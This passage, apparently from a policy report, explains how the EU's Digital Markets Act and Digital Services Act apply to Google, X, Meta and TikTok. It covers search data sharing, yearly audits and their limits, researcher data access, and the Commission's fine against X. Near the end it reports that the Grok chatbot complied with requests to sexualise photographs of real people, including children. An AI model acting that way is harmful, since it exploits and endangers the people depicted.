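On 16 July 2026 the Commission told Google in detail how to comply. The European Commission's *Commission provides guidance to Google for AI interoperability on Android* (2026) says that Google must share the data it uses to improve its own search, after several layers of anonymisation. AI chatbots that offer search can receive it too. Google may first assess whether a recipient poses serious security or privacy risks. Recipients must accept contracts and audits. PPC Land reports that the price depends on what sharing costs Google rather than on what Google thinks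 the data is worth, which is close to how regulators set telephone charges.

In its *Comments on the Proposed Measures for Google Search Data Sharing* (2026), the Knight-Georgetown Institute expected data sharing to reduce the advantage Google gets from its scale. That seems plausible, though a competitor also needs users, and Google still has about 90% of the European market.

Google challenged the European Commission's order to share search data at the EU's General Court in late September. It said the order would make it share "people's private search history without sufficient anonymization" (Schwartz, 2026, *Google Appeals European Commission's DMA Requirement To Share Search History Data*). It also asked the court to suspend the order while the case continues (The News International, 2026, *Google challenges EU ruling that could open its search services to rivals*). Under the order,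 sharing starts in January 2027.

### The audited profiling report

Article 15 requires each gatekeeper to describe how it profiles consumers. Profiling means using personal data to predict things such as a person's interests or behaviour. An independent auditor checks the description, and the gatekeeper updates it at least once a year. This audit is separate from the audits of compliance with the Digital Services Act.

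The full report goes to the Commission, which passes the audited description to the European Data Protection Board, a body of national privacy regulators. The regulators can use it to enforce data protection law. The company publishes an overview, which may leave out business secrets.

For each of a company's services, the overviews generally list the kinds of data used, such as searches, viewing history and responses to advertisements, along with their purposes, how long the company keeps them and which settings users can change. A reader could learn that a video service uses viewing history to recommend videos, but not how much weight it gives to that history. The regulators' version is more detailed, but the auditor is still checking a description of profiling. A hotel or a newspaper could not learn from either version whether a service had ranked it fairly.

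### AI assistants under the Act

AI assistants can benefit from the Act without becoming gatekeepers. Besides opening search data to chatbots, the July orders require Google to let Android users activate a competing assistant by voice and use it to do things in other apps, such as book a taxi. Users should see these changes from July 2027.

It is less clear whether the Act's duties can apply to an AI assistant. The Act already lists "virtual assistants" among the services it regulates, and defines them as software that processes questions or tasks and, in response, gives access to other services or controls connected devices. ChatGPT arguably fits this definition when it searches the web or works through another company's app, but fits poorly when it answers from what its model learned in training. The Commission could designate a large assistant as a virtual assistant or as a search engine,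 but the EU's legislators would have to amend the Act to add a category for generative AI. Google's designated services do not include its assistant, Gemini.

The July decision on Google Search also leaves out AI Overviews and AI Mode, Google's conversational search. According to the European Commission's *Commission fines Google €890 million for breaches of the Digital Markets Act* (2026), Google has proposed how to apply the decision's principles to them and is still discussing the proposal with the Commission. PPC Land thinks the reasoning could serve as a template for AI. It fits an assistant that compares hotels and starts a booking better than it fits a summary of web pages, because the assistant looks much like the hotel service in the decision and the summary looks more like ordinary search output. A Frankfurt court has already interpreted the idea of a separate product narrowly in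 a case about AI Overviews.

### How close this comes to common carriage

| | Telephone carrier under the 1934 Act | Gatekeeper under the Digital Markets Act |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Must serve anyone on reasonable request | Must offer business users fair general conditions of access to its search engine, app store or social network |
| Equal treatment | No unjust discrimination between customers | No better ranking for its own services; fair conditions for ranking |
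| Help for competitors | Connects their lines if the FCC orders it | Shares search data; opens some phone and messaging functions |
| Prices | Must be just and reasonable | No general control, but fair terms for search data and some other access |
| Inspection | FCC may examine accounts, records and correspondence | Commission may demand data and algorithms, and inspect premises |

Article 6(5) applies directly to results pages, whereas Ohio's common law claim relied on treating them as a carrier's cargo. The Commission can usually test for favouritism by comparing Google's services with others on the same page.

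The rule works best when the gatekeeper has a service of its own in the ranking. The meaning of "fair" conditions is less certain when the gatekeeper ranks only services it doesn't own. The Commission began to look at this in November 2025, when it opened an investigation into whether Google was unfairly demoting news publishers' pages that carried material from commercial partners. Google says the policy behind those demotions protects users from spam.

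Unlike the Texas law, Article 6(5) does not require a gatekeeper to balance political opinions or to host posts it would rather remove. This makes the duty easier to define and less of a threat to the gatekeeper's freedom of speech. But the rule would not have helped the people who posted the school notice in the earlier example, because a gatekeeper that ranks someone else's quiz above the notice is not favouring its own service.

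## Yearly independent audits under the Digital Services Act

The Digital Markets Act mainly protects businesses that depend on a large platform. The Digital Services Act, which the EU also adopted in 2022, deals with harm to users and society, so its rules on feeds apply even if the company has no product of its own to favour. It also makes the largest services pay an outside firm to check their compliance every year.

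### Extra duties for very large services

The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Services Act* (2022) sets basic duties for online platforms and stricter ones for platforms and search engines with at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population. The European Commission designates these larger services and enforces the stricter duties itself. According to Peers's *Digital Services Act* (2026), nearly half of the companies on the list are not American, including TikTok, Temu, Booking.com and Zalando. In August 2026 the Commission added Roblox and Reddit as platforms and ChatGPT as a search engine.

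Under Article 34, a designated service must assess its systemic risks at least once a year. These include the spread of illegal content and harm to fundamental rights, elections, public health and minors. The company must consider how its recommender system, content moderation, advertising and use of data affect each risk. It must also assess the risks before it launches any feature likely to have a critical impact on them. TikTok did not do this before launching a programme in France and Spain in 2024 that rewarded people for watching videos. It withdrew the programme after the Commission opened proceedings.

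Article 35 then requires the company to take "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures against the risks it has found in its own feed. These measures can include changing the recommender, but the Act doesn't specify how to rank content. The company chooses the remedies, and others judge whether it has done enough.

Article 27 requires nearly all online platforms, apart from small companies, to state the main parameters of their recommender systems in plain language, including which criteria matter most and why. They don't have to publish the weights. If a service offers several versions of its feed, users must be able to switch between them easily at any time. Article 38 requires very large services to offer at least one version that is not based on profiling. Such a feed could show the newest posts first, or the most popular ones in the country, but it could not use predictions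 about what an individual user will click on or share.

### How an audit works

The yearly audit under Article 37 covers all the due diligence duties in the Act, from handling complaints to reducing systemic risks, as well as any commitments the company has made under the Act's codes of conduct.

The auditor must have expertise in risk management and the technical skill to audit algorithms. According to Article 37 in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*, it must not have sold the company other services related to the audited matters in the 12 months before the audit, and must promise not to do so in the 12 months after it. It may not audit the same company under the Act for more than ten years in a row or accept a fee that depends on the result. A firm that audits the company's financial accounts can still qualify.

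During the audit the company has to open its premises, hand over all relevant data and answer questions. The auditor can ask for personal data, internal documents, access to computer systems and test environments, and interviews with engineers. For each obligation, it then reaches one of three conclusions:

- positive, if it is confident that the company complied;
- positive with comments, if the company complied but the auditor recommends improvements or has remarks on the company's benchmarks;
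- negative, if it is confident that the company did not comply.

The overall opinion uses the same three labels and is negative if any one conclusion is negative. An auditor that lacks the evidence to choose any of the three must explain why.

If the audit result is not fully positive, the company has one month to adopt a follow-up report on how it will carry out the auditor's recommendations. It may reject a recommendation, but it must give reasons and describe what it will do instead. Under Article 42, it must publish the audit report, the follow-up report and its own risk assessment within three months of receiving the audit. The first auditors finished in late August 2024, so companies published those reports in late November.

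The company may remove confidential information from the published versions, along with anything that would endanger security or harm users. The Commission and the national regulator still receive the full text, with the company's reasons for each removal.

### What auditors have to test

The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/436* (2024) requires auditors to reach their conclusions with "reasonable assurance", a term from financial auditing that means a high but not absolute level of confidence. Financial auditing also has a weaker standard, limited assurance, under which an auditor can say only that it noticed nothing wrong.

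For every obligation, an auditor has to examine the company's internal controls and analyse how the relevant systems work, for example from documents and logs. The auditor has to test an algorithm only if it has reasonable doubts about what the company has told it, or if it considers a test necessary. The regulation's recitals, which explain the rules but are not binding by themselves, go further and state that methods for auditing algorithms should include tests. They mention simulated environments, automated data collection from the live service and deliberate attempts to make a system fail. Auditors can therefore test a feed thoroughly, but can usually choose not to.

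The regulation also requires auditors to base their criteria on the benchmarks that the company uses to monitor itself. Some input from the company is unavoidable, because the Act uses vague words like "timely" and "frequently". Holznagel (2025) reports Facebook's definitions in *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits*. An answer to a complaint was "timely" if it came within 72 hours. A user "frequently" posted manifestly illegal content after seven violations in a year, and penalties started with a 24-hour block.

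The accounting firm EY, which audited Facebook, stated in its contract with Meta that it would not give opinions on legal interpretation. Holznagel found no instance in which EY told Meta that it had misread the law. Auditors who work this way mostly check whether a company meets standards it set for itself.

### Results so far

EY, Deloitte and KPMG carried out 17 of the first 19 audits, according to *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (Albert, 2025). FTI Consulting audited X, and Holistic AI, which specialises in testing AI systems, audited Wikipedia. In the second round, only X and AliExpress changed auditors.

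KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) gives the fullest count of the results. KPMG audited TikTok, AliExpress and Amazon in the first round, so it is partly describing its own work, but anyone can check the figures against the published reports.

| | Reports from late 2024 | Reports from late 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Services with a report | 19 | 23 |
| Negative overall opinions | 16 | 19 |
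| Positive conclusions on single obligations | 72% | 79% |
| Positive with comments | 17% | 15% |
| Negative | 11% | 6% |
| Negative on recommender duties (Articles 27 and 38) | 13–25%, depending on the provision | 0% |

The overall opinions look much worse than the conclusions behind them because a single failure makes the overall opinion negative. A service that fails one of 80 obligations gets the same overall opinion as one that fails 40. In the second round, only Stripchat, a pornography site, received a fully positive overall opinion. Temu and XNXX, another pornography site, were due to publish their first reports but had not done so by December 2025.

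The percentages for individual obligations also leave out any obligation on which the auditor reached no conclusion. These gaps matter most for systemic risk. In the second round, auditors gave a fully positive conclusion on the basic duty to assess risks at only 32% of services and reached no conclusion at 18%. For the duty to reduce those risks, the figures were 30% and 17%.

Auditors no longer reach negative conclusions on recommenders, which seems to be a clear improvement. But between 18% and 30% of conclusions came with comments, depending on the provision, and for the Article 38 option another 5% of services got no conclusion. KPMG notes that many services still say too little about how they weight their parameters. In the quiz and school notice example, a company could probably name clicks and shares as its main parameters and pass with a comment, without disclosing that a share counts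 ten times as much as a click.

Companies published a third round of reports around the end of November 2026. Scott and Jahangir (2026), in *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports*, describe a searchable library of the documents that people can query through an AI assistant. According to Compact's *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act*, the audits in this round were expected to also cover companies' commitments on disinformation and new rules on giving researchers data. KPMG published its count of the second round in January 2026, so comparable figures for the third may appear in early 2027.

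### Obligations that auditors skip

In the first round, EY reached no conclusion on 14 provisions for Facebook, including the main ones on assessing and reducing systemic risks. KPMG left six provisions out of its TikTok audit. The Commission was already investigating both companies. EY argued that it could not be confident whether Facebook complied, because the Commission might have significant evidence that EY had not seen.

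The European Contact Group, an industry body that includes the large accounting firms, had recommended this approach. Albert suspects that the firms also fear legal trouble if the Commission later contradicts them. Holznagel replies that the Act contains no exception for obligations under investigation, and that EY said Meta had cooperated fully. His argument is convincing because an audit opinion doesn't bind the Commission, and an auditor can state what evidence it had. Regulators also tend to investigate the obligations that matter most, so an audit that skips them leaves out what the public most needs checked.

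The gaps can last for years. The Commission opened several of its investigations in the first half of 2024, and in late 2025 EY still gave no overall opinion on Facebook or Instagram. By then the Commission had not formally said whether auditors may withhold an overall opinion.

### Samples of 25

Auditors can't examine every decision a platform makes, so they take samples. *Doing Audits Right?* (Sekwenz, Gsenger and colleagues, 2025) compared how the first 19 services and their auditors described their sampling. EY was the most specific. If something happened more than 250 times, EY checked 25 cases, and if it found a problem, it checked at least 15 more. KPMG said it took larger samples where the risk was higher, and Deloitte said it sometimes relied on judgment instead of statistics, but neither explained its choices in much detail.

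A sample of 25 is good at finding common failures and poor at finding rare ones. Suppose a platform fails to send a required notice in 2% of cases. The probability that a random sample of 25 contains no failure is:

$$0.98^{25} \approx 0.60$$

If a platform failed in 2% of cases, the auditor would miss the problem 60% of the time, although it would affect 20,000 people on a platform that makes a million decisions. If the platform failed in 10% of cases, the auditor would miss the problem only about 7% of the time.

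Small samples are much better suited to checking office procedures, which should work the same way every time, than feeds, which differ for each user. The Commission's regulation requires auditors to consider personalisation when they choose a sample, but Sekwenz and colleagues found little explanation of how the samples related to particular risks.

### Checking whether users can change their feed

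Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Checkbox*, compared first-round audits of YouTube, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok. They coded how the auditors had checked three sets of rules, on control over recommendations, advertising to minors and advertising based on sensitive data. They had only the public versions, so the confidential annexes may describe more thorough work. For Article 27's rule that users must be able to change their feed, they found three different checks:

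| Service | Auditor | Check |
|---|---|---|
| YouTube | EY | Compared recommendations before and after changing the options |
| Facebook and Instagram | EY | Confirmed that the options existed and were easy to reach |
| TikTok | KPMG | Could not establish that the options had worked throughout the audited period |

EY's reports on Facebook and Instagram were nearly identical in their methods and conclusions. Some overlap is natural, since the same company runs both services and may use the same settings menu for both. But people use the two feeds differently, so an auditor that had studied how each feed behaved would probably have written two different reports.

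TikTok had changed its recommender during the year, and KPMG wrote that "we could not obtain sufficient evidence to assess all the changes made". Solarova and colleagues observe that TikTok received negative conclusions where KPMG admitted such limits, while YouTube and Meta passed with evidence that was no stronger. This difference in treatment gives auditors a reason not to look too closely. The negative conclusions also fit poorly with the Commission's regulation, under which a negative conclusion is supposed to mean that the auditor is confident the company broke the rule.

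Before EY audited Facebook, campaigners had pointed out that the app soon returned users to the profiled feed after they chose one without profiling. Holznagel notes that EY did not object to this. In October 2025, an Amsterdam court ordered Meta to make the choice permanent for users in the Netherlands.

Automated accounts could have revealed this. Solarova and colleagues recommend audits in which software imitates users and records what the service shows them. A test of the Article 38 option might work as follows:

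1. Create 200 accounts and have them watch fitness videos for an hour a day over 20 days. Create another 100 with no viewing history and profiling turned off.
2. Turn profiling off on half of the fitness accounts.
3. Have every account open and close the app daily for another ten days without choosing any videos, and record what share of the recommendations are about fitness.

The results, with invented figures, might look like this:

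| | Fitness videos before the switch | Fitness videos after the switch |
|---|---|---|
| Fitness accounts that keep profiling on | 40% | 41% |
| Fitness accounts that turn profiling off | 40% | 11% |
| Accounts with no history | 10% | 10% |

Here the option works, because accounts that turn profiling off see about as many fitness videos as accounts with no history. If fitness videos fell only to 25% of their feed, the feed would probably still be using their viewing history. If the share fell to 11% but was back at 40% the next morning, the auditor would have found the same problem as Facebook's. The accounts that keep profiling on show whether the feed changed for some other reason, such as a sudden rise in the popularity of fitness videos.

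Testing how a recommender system behaves can also show whether the company's explanations are true. Solarova and colleagues cite research on accounts that had never commented on anything. For 34% of the videos it showed these accounts, TikTok said it had recommended the video because the user had commented on similar ones. An auditor who only checked that TikTok displayed explanations would have missed these false ones.

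Such tests have weaknesses too. Each platform needs its own software, the accounts do not behave much like real people, and other researchers often can't reproduce the results. The results are also easy to misread. Solarova and colleagues sketch a test that a platform would fail if teenagers' accounts did not see significantly fewer advertisements matching their interests than adults' accounts did. But a platform that does not profile teenagers could still fail, because a small test can miss a real difference and because an advertisement for running shoes may appear beside a fitness video without any profile of the viewer.

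Reading the code can show things that tests with automated accounts can't, such as which data a ranking model receives. EY did some of this at YouTube, comparing the recommender's code and documentation with the parameters YouTube had published, a useful check that outsiders can't make. But in the same report, EY declined to give "any form of assurance on the design, operation, and monitoring" of YouTube's algorithms. KPMG's report on TikTok and Deloitte's on LinkedIn contained similar disclaimers.

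### Are paid auditors too lenient?

An auditor that criticises a client too harshly may lose the contract, and some firms could lose much more because they also audit the client's financial accounts. EY does this for Alphabet, Meta and Apple, and Deloitte does it for Microsoft. The ban on other services related to the DSA audit doesn't cover financial auditing.

Auditors gave 19 of 23 services a negative overall opinion, which suggests they weren't simply trying to please their clients. Between the first and second yearly rounds, the share of negative conclusions rose from 15% to 43% on the duty to tell people who report illegal content what the company has decided and how they can challenge it. Wikipedia kept the same auditor but went from no negative conclusions to the highest share of any service, although KPMG's way of counting makes the exact share unreliable.

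Most of these failures are easy to establish. Two auditors with the same records would probably agree on whether a notice went out on time. Negative conclusions about systemic risk, which takes judgment to assess, are much rarer, and only X received any in the first round. Albert found that most auditors had checked whether a company had a documented process for assessing risks, not whether it had assessed them well. At least three auditors recommended a clearer policy on when a new feature needs its own risk assessment, without saying whether any particular feature had needed one. EDRi's *Five lessons from three years of risk assessments* says that the companies' first assessments did not sufficiently analyse how recommendation algorithms shape risks, so auditors had grounds for criticism.

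The law's vagueness explains some of this caution. Nobody has settled how much a platform must do to protect an election, so an auditor has little to measure against. But FTI Consulting, which audited X under the same law, was much tougher. It reported basic gaps in how X had assessed the influence of its recommender, moderation and advertising systems. X said it had separately assessed the risks from its use of data, but did not give FTI the assessment. X also had a policy of leaving borderline posts up but showing them to fewer people. FTI objected that X had treated this policy only as a safeguard, when it could also be a source of risk.

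X declined to follow these recommendations, citing the Commission's investigation, and then replaced FTI with BDO, a member of the European Contact Group. In its report for 24 August 2024 to 30 June 2025 (X, 2025), BDO reached no conclusion on the obligations under investigation. According to KPMG, BDO found no violation of any single obligation but still gave a negative overall opinion because so many investigations were open.

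Companies may change auditors for good reasons, and Holznagel acknowledges that X may have complied less well than other companies. X had chosen and paid FTI, which shows that auditors can be harsh on the clients who pay them. But FTI lost the work after one year, and other auditors almost certainly noticed.

The negative opinions are good evidence that paid auditors will report clear failures, but much weaker evidence that they would challenge a client over how its feed ranks posts, because most have avoided that question. Auditors reached no negative conclusions on recommenders in the second round, possibly because companies had improved their disclosures, because the auditors had checked only simple things, or both.

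If the European Commission chose the auditors, as the FCC can for telephone carriers, and billed the companies for the audits, a company could no longer replace an auditor that criticized it. The auditors would still need the Commission to define an adequate risk assessment.

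## Regulator and researcher access to platform systems: the case of X

Under the Digital Services Act, a platform chooses and pays its auditor, but regulators and researchers it does not choose also have rights of access. Regulators can demand data and explanations and inspect offices, and researchers can obtain data to study systemic risks. The European Commission has enforced the researchers' rights most fully against X, which it fined €120 million in December 2025, partly for obstructing researchers' access.

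### What regulators can demand

Each EU country has a Digital Services Coordinator, the national authority that supervises compliance with the Act. Under Article 40(1), a very large service must give the Commission, or the coordinator of the country where it has its EU base, the data they need to check its compliance. Officials must give reasons for the request and allow a reasonable time to respond. Article 40(3) also requires the service to explain the design, logic, functioning and testing of its algorithms, including its recommender. In the quiz and school notice example, officials could ask why the company raised the weight on shares and what its own experiments showed about the effects.

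Two further articles give the Commission stronger powers. Article 69 lets its inspectors enter a company's premises, copy records, question staff and have them explain how the algorithms work. Article 72 lets the Commission order access to databases and algorithms, make the company preserve documents, and appoint outside experts to help. A company that resists an inspection or gives misleading answers can be fined up to 1% of its annual worldwide turnover, compared with up to 6% for breaking the Act's main duties.

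The FCC has similar powers over telephone companies, and officials in both systems must keep business secrets confidential. Outsiders therefore rarely see how the European Commission does this work. According to Tech Policy Press' *What the EU’s X Decision Reveals About How the DSA is Enforced*, the Commission presumes that the evidence it collects, including its own questions to companies, should stay undisclosed. Much of what the public knows comes from the decision against X. Republicans on the U.S. House Judiciary Committee obtained the decision by subpoena and released it in January 2026. The Commission published its own version nearly four months later, in May according to MLex's *X’s EU digital services law fine decision published* (2026).

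### Two routes for researchers

Article 40(12) covers data that anyone can see on a service, such as public posts. Researchers need more of this data than they can copy by hand. They apply to the company, which must give them access without undue delay, and in real time where that is technically possible. They must be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding, protect the data, and use it solely for research that contributes to understanding systemic risks in the EU.

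Article 40(4) covers data that the public can't see, and here a regulator, not the company, decides who qualifies. These vetted researchers must also belong to a research organisation and promise to publish their results free of charge. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2050* (2025), in force since 29 October 2025, sets out the procedure. It lists examples of data that researchers might request, including what individual users saw and how they reacted, the data behind personalised recommendations, and the results of A/B tests, in which a company tries a change on some users and compares them with the rest. A researcher could use such data to find out whether the school notice lost readers because the company had changed a weight, whereas public data might show only that few people viewed it.

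### A vetted request, step by step

A sociologist in Spain might want to see a platform's A/B tests on the ranking of local news. If the platform has its EU base in Ireland, as X does, she can apply through the Spanish coordinator or directly to the Irish one, but the Irish one decides in either case, according to the European Commission's *What is the Digital Services Act (DSA)?*. The Irish regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, tells applicants in *Vetted Researcher Data Access* to consider first whether public data would be enough.

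The platform must publish a catalogue of the data that researchers can request. The catalogue need not be complete, and the sociologist may ask for data it leaves out. If the regulator approves her application, it sends the platform a "reasoned request" that sets the dates and conditions of access. These conditions might include a secure environment, where she can analyse the data without taking a copy away. The platform must not add its own conditions on deleting data or using standard software.

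The platform can then ask the regulator to amend the request, but only if it does not have the data or if access would cause significant vulnerabilities in the security of its service or the protection of confidential information, "in particular trade secrets". Hannes Snellman's *Art. 40 DSA* reproduces these two grounds. The platform must propose another way to provide access. The regulator considers how likely and how severe the harm would be, and whether the conditions already set would prevent that harm. According to a recital in the 2025 regulation, commercial considerations are a reason to change how researchers get the data, but not to refuse it automatically.

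| Step | Time limit |
|---|---|
| Regulator decides whether to send the request | 80 working days, longer if it gives reasons |
| Platform asks for an amendment | 15 days |
| Regulator decides on the amendment | 15 days |
| Platform asks for mediation | 5 working days |
| The two sides agree on a mediator and begin | 20 working days |
| Mediation ends | 40 working days |

The regulator may decline mediation, but if mediation goes ahead, the platform pays for it. Either side can also go to court. If every stage takes the maximum time allowed, the sociologist waits 145 working days and 30 calendar days, or about 33 weeks, not counting public holidays. That wait may be tolerable for a study of local news, but it is far too long for an election campaign.

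The Commission's online portal must show an overview of each request that a regulator sends to a platform. It need not list applications that regulators reject, and there appears to be no official public total of requests made, granted and contested. Some vetted research is under way. For example, the campaign group AlgorithmWatch is using this route to study Google's AI Overviews, according to *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026).

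### The proceedings against X

The Commission opened proceedings against X on 18 December 2023, less than four months after the Act's stricter duties began to apply to it. The case has since split into several parts.

| Subject | Began | Latest known state |
|---|---|---|
| Blue checkmarks, advertising archive and researcher access | December 2023 | Fine of €120 million in December 2025; X has until about mid-January 2027 to make the promised changes |
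| X's court challenge to the fine | February 2026 | Pending at the EU's General Court |
| Illegal content and systemic risks, including the recommender | December 2023 | Unfinished in July 2026 |
| Grok | January 2026 | No outcome by 3 December 2026 |

The Commission fined X on three grounds. X misled users by selling the blue checkmark, which once showed that Twitter had confirmed an account's identity, to anyone who paid. Its archive of advertisements was unreliable and hard to search. It also obstructed access to public data, which accounted for €40 million of the fine, according to *What the X Fine Reveals About Data Access Under Article 40* (Marsh and Seiling, 2026). Bloomberg's *Musk’s X Fined as EU Escalates Free-Speech Clash With US* (2025) reported that the total was lower than expected and that the Commission did not base it on the revenues of Elon Musk's other businesses.

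The European Commission's *Commission Decision of 5.12.2025* (2025) describes how officials gathered evidence through written questions, interviews and their own tests of X's website. It does not mention an inspection of X's offices. Officials had little need for one, because anyone could buy a checkmark, search the archive or apply for data. A recommender is much harder for outsiders to judge, and the Commission has taken much longer over that part of the case.

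### How X handled applications

Twitter had given thousands of academics free access to its data, but X ended that programme in 2023. Marsh and Seiling report that for five months after Article 40(12) took effect, X had no defined process for assessing applications and granted none. By May 2024 it had accepted 4.7% of applications. It told the Commission that three employees worked on applications part-time. X replied that it answered 96.4% of applicants within a certain number of days, but the number of days is redacted in the published decision.

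A low acceptance rate could partly reflect poor applications. X pointed out that the Commission had studied in depth only the applications where X's reasoning looked especially weak. That is a reasonable criticism of the sample, but the Commission also objected to the rules X applied to all applicants.

X insisted that research contribute "directly and exclusively" to understanding systemic risks in the EU. Marsh and Seiling imagine an American who wants to study attempts to manipulate elections in several countries, some of them in the EU. X would have rejected her because she lived outside the EU, was studying the behaviour of users instead of the design of X, and would be studying some posts about other countries. The Commission answered that the word "solely" in Article 40(12) limits what researchers may do with the data, and that a comparison with other countries can contribute to understanding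 European risks. The article does not require researchers to live in the EU.

X also charged for access at first and later capped it at a million posts a month. It argued that research grants often cover such fees, that one applicant had asked for only 250,000 posts, and that other platforms allowed less. The Commission found both the fees and the cap unlawful but did not find a breach in X's initial six-month access period.

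X argued more convincingly that if regulators treat past generosity, such as Twitter's old academic programme, as the standard, other companies may be less willing to do more than the law requires. But Article 40(12) created a separate duty, so ending the programme was not itself the offence.

### Scraping and privacy

X's terms of service banned scraping (using software to copy what appears on a website) without its written consent. X supplies posts in bulk through its API, but the API does not show which posts X's recommender picks for a particular user. To learn that, researchers need something like the automated accounts that watch fitness videos in the earlier example, and the ban put anyone who ran such accounts on X at legal risk. X sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate in 2023 over research that involved scraping, although an American judge dismissed the case.

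Other platforms' APIs also omit some data. *Platforms' Research API Data Access* (2026) describes a gap between what users see and what researchers can retrieve, and attributes it largely to the Act's failure to define "publicly accessible data".

X made four arguments for the ban:

- scrapers can send billions of requests and slow the service for ordinary users;
- they endanger privacy, as when the company Clearview collected people's photographs from social media;
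- a duty to admit them would violate X's property rights and its freedom to run its business;
- developers who could scrape would stop buying access.

The Commission answered that it wanted an exception only for researchers who meet the conditions of Article 40(12). X could still use technical checks to identify and block everyone else. If the exception is this narrow, lost sales are a weak objection, because the only sales X could lose are those to researchers whom the law entitles to free access.

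On privacy, the Commission noted that X was selling the same data to commercial customers, and that a hostile government could afford to buy it. X had invited rejected researchers to consider its paid plans, and few of its rejections mentioned privacy or security. These facts are strong evidence that privacy was not X's main reason for refusing researchers. Sharing the data could still harm the people who wrote the posts, so researchers still have to protect it.

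X said that researchers could have asked for permission to scrape, and that none had. The Commission replied that X had never told them how to ask, and that waiting for permission would be an undue delay. But X may find it hard to tell a qualified researcher from a commercial scraper if neither has identified itself. Marsh and Seiling expect X will sometimes block qualified researchers, who will then have to prove they meet the conditions. The ruling therefore reduces researchers' legal risk more than their practical difficulties.

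### The censorship charge

President Trump called the fine censorship. A few weeks later the State Department announced sanctions on five people, including Thierry Breton, the former EU commissioner who had overseen the start of the case, according to BSS's *EU accepts X's plan to fix digital content violations* (2026). Tech Policy Press' *How the House Judiciary GOP Misread Europe's €120 Million X Decision* reports that House Republicans called the Commission's reasoning "weak and a pretext for censorship". The House Judiciary Committee's *The Foreign Censorship Threat Part II* (2026) alleges that the Commission has gained enough control over online speech worldwide to suppress narratives that threaten its power.

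Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner now responsible, said that the decision was about transparency and had nothing to do with censorship. The grounds for the fine support her, because X can relabel its checkmarks, repair its archive and give researchers access without removing or demoting any posts. Marsh and Seiling also correct the committee's claim that researchers wanted X's "coveted" internal data, since the case concerned only public data.

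The charge is more serious for the unfinished part of the case, which concerns whether X does enough about illegal content and risks to public debate. A finding against X could push it to demote lawful posts, and researchers' data might supply some of the evidence for that finding.

### The appeal and the action plan

The EU's courts received three challenges to the fine on 16 February 2026, one each from X's companies, X.AI Holdings and Musk, according to heise online's *Elon Musk's X takes action against EU million-euro fine for DSA violations*. In a statement quoted by Bitdefender, X accused the Commission of "grave procedural errors" and suggested "prosecutorial bias".

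In its court challenge to the Commission's fine under the Digital Services Act, X complains about its access to the evidence. Only X's outside advisers could see the full file, in a room at the Commission, for five working days in August 2024. X said that officials watched them and that computers crashed. The Commission noted that the advisers had not asked for more days, and it extended X's deadline for a written reply to late September. The General Court has not yet ruled on whether X had fair access. X's case is the first court challenge to a fine under the Act, so the judgment will probably affect how the Commission runs later cases.

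In July 2026 the Commission accepted X's action plan (European Commission, *Commission accepts X’s action plan to comply with Digital Services Act*, 2026). X promised free access to public data, faster decisions on applications, and terms that no longer forbid eligible researchers from scraping it. Tech Policy Press' *What X’s Corrected Action Under the DSA Fixes on Data Access* finds that these commitments address the Commission's objections almost point by point. X has also renamed its "verified" accounts "premium".

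X has six months to make the changes and must then submit an outside audit of them. The national coordinators, who advise the Commission through the European Board for Digital Services, considered the plan insufficient because of its audit arrangements. The Commission accepted it anyway after clarifying several points. The board had good reason to worry, because auditors of the large platforms have often avoided difficult questions.

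### Election data in the Berlin courts

Some researchers have gone to national courts instead of waiting for the Commission. In early 2025 Democracy Reporting International, a Berlin nonprofit, sought an emergency order from the Berlin Regional Court for access to public data from X, which it wanted in order to study the campaign before Germany's federal election on 23 February. The Society for Civil Rights, a German legal group, supported the case. The court granted the order on 6 February, but X challenged it, and the election took place before the dispute was resolved. In May the court ruled against the researchers because the case had not been urgent enough for emergency proceedings, but it accepted that they could sue in Germany rather than Ireland.

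Democracy Reporting International tried again before Hungary's election in April 2026. This time, in February, Berlin's higher regional court ordered X to provide the data. These cases suggest that a national court can act in time to be useful in an election, but only if researchers apply early and the company does not delay for long.

### Findings against Meta and TikTok

The Commission opened investigations covering researcher access at TikTok in February 2024 and at Facebook and Instagram that April. On 24 October 2025, it preliminarily found that all three had burdensome procedures that often left researchers with partial or unreliable data. Meta denied breaking the law and said it had already improved its tools. TikTok argued that easing its safeguards would bring the Digital Services Act into conflict with EU data protection law.

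For vetted requests, the 2025 regulation addresses part of TikTok's objection by stating that a platform has a legal basis under data protection law for sharing the personal data that a regulator's request specifies. It doesn't settle the question for public data, which was the subject of the preliminary findings. Such findings carry no fine, and a company can reply to them or offer changes. The wider investigation of TikTok, including its treatment of researchers, was still open when the Commission fined X, according to MLex (2025).

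### The recommender

On 17 January 2025, five weeks before the German election, the Commission demanded that X hand over internal documents on its recommender and recent changes to it by 15 February. X also had to preserve documents about any further changes until the end of the year, and give officials access to some of its commercial APIs so that they could examine content moderation and how accounts go viral.

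The order to preserve documents matters because ranking weights change often. By the time officials ask why a politician's posts spread so widely in January, the formula that spread them may no longer exist. Internal records could also settle whether X runs the code it publishes, which its August 2026 release left open.

In January 2026 the Commission widened this part of the case to cover X's plan to base its recommender on Grok, the AI model developed by Musk's company xAI. The Commission has not announced a decision on the recommender.

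### Grok

The Commission opened a separate investigation of Grok the same month. Around the turn of the year, X users had asked the chatbot to undress people, including children, in photographs, and it had complied. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) cites an estimate of at least 23,000 sexualised images of children.

X should arguably have foreseen this. Vergnolle found that none of X's three annual risk reports assessed Grok, and that one classed the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". She argues that Grok, which comes in three versions, is either part of X or a related system, so X had to assess it. xAI's takeover of X in March 2025 supports her argument. If the Commission disagreed, a platform could keep a risky feature out of its assessment by assigning it to a sister company.

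An EU ban on AI tools that digitally undress people took effect in early December 2026, but Vergnolle doubts that Europe needs new rules as much as it needs to enforce its existing ones. The X case gives her view some support. The Commission asked X about the risks of AI-generated content in March 2024, and X answered by the end of April, about twenty months before the scandal.

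## Trade-secret objections and how courts have answered them

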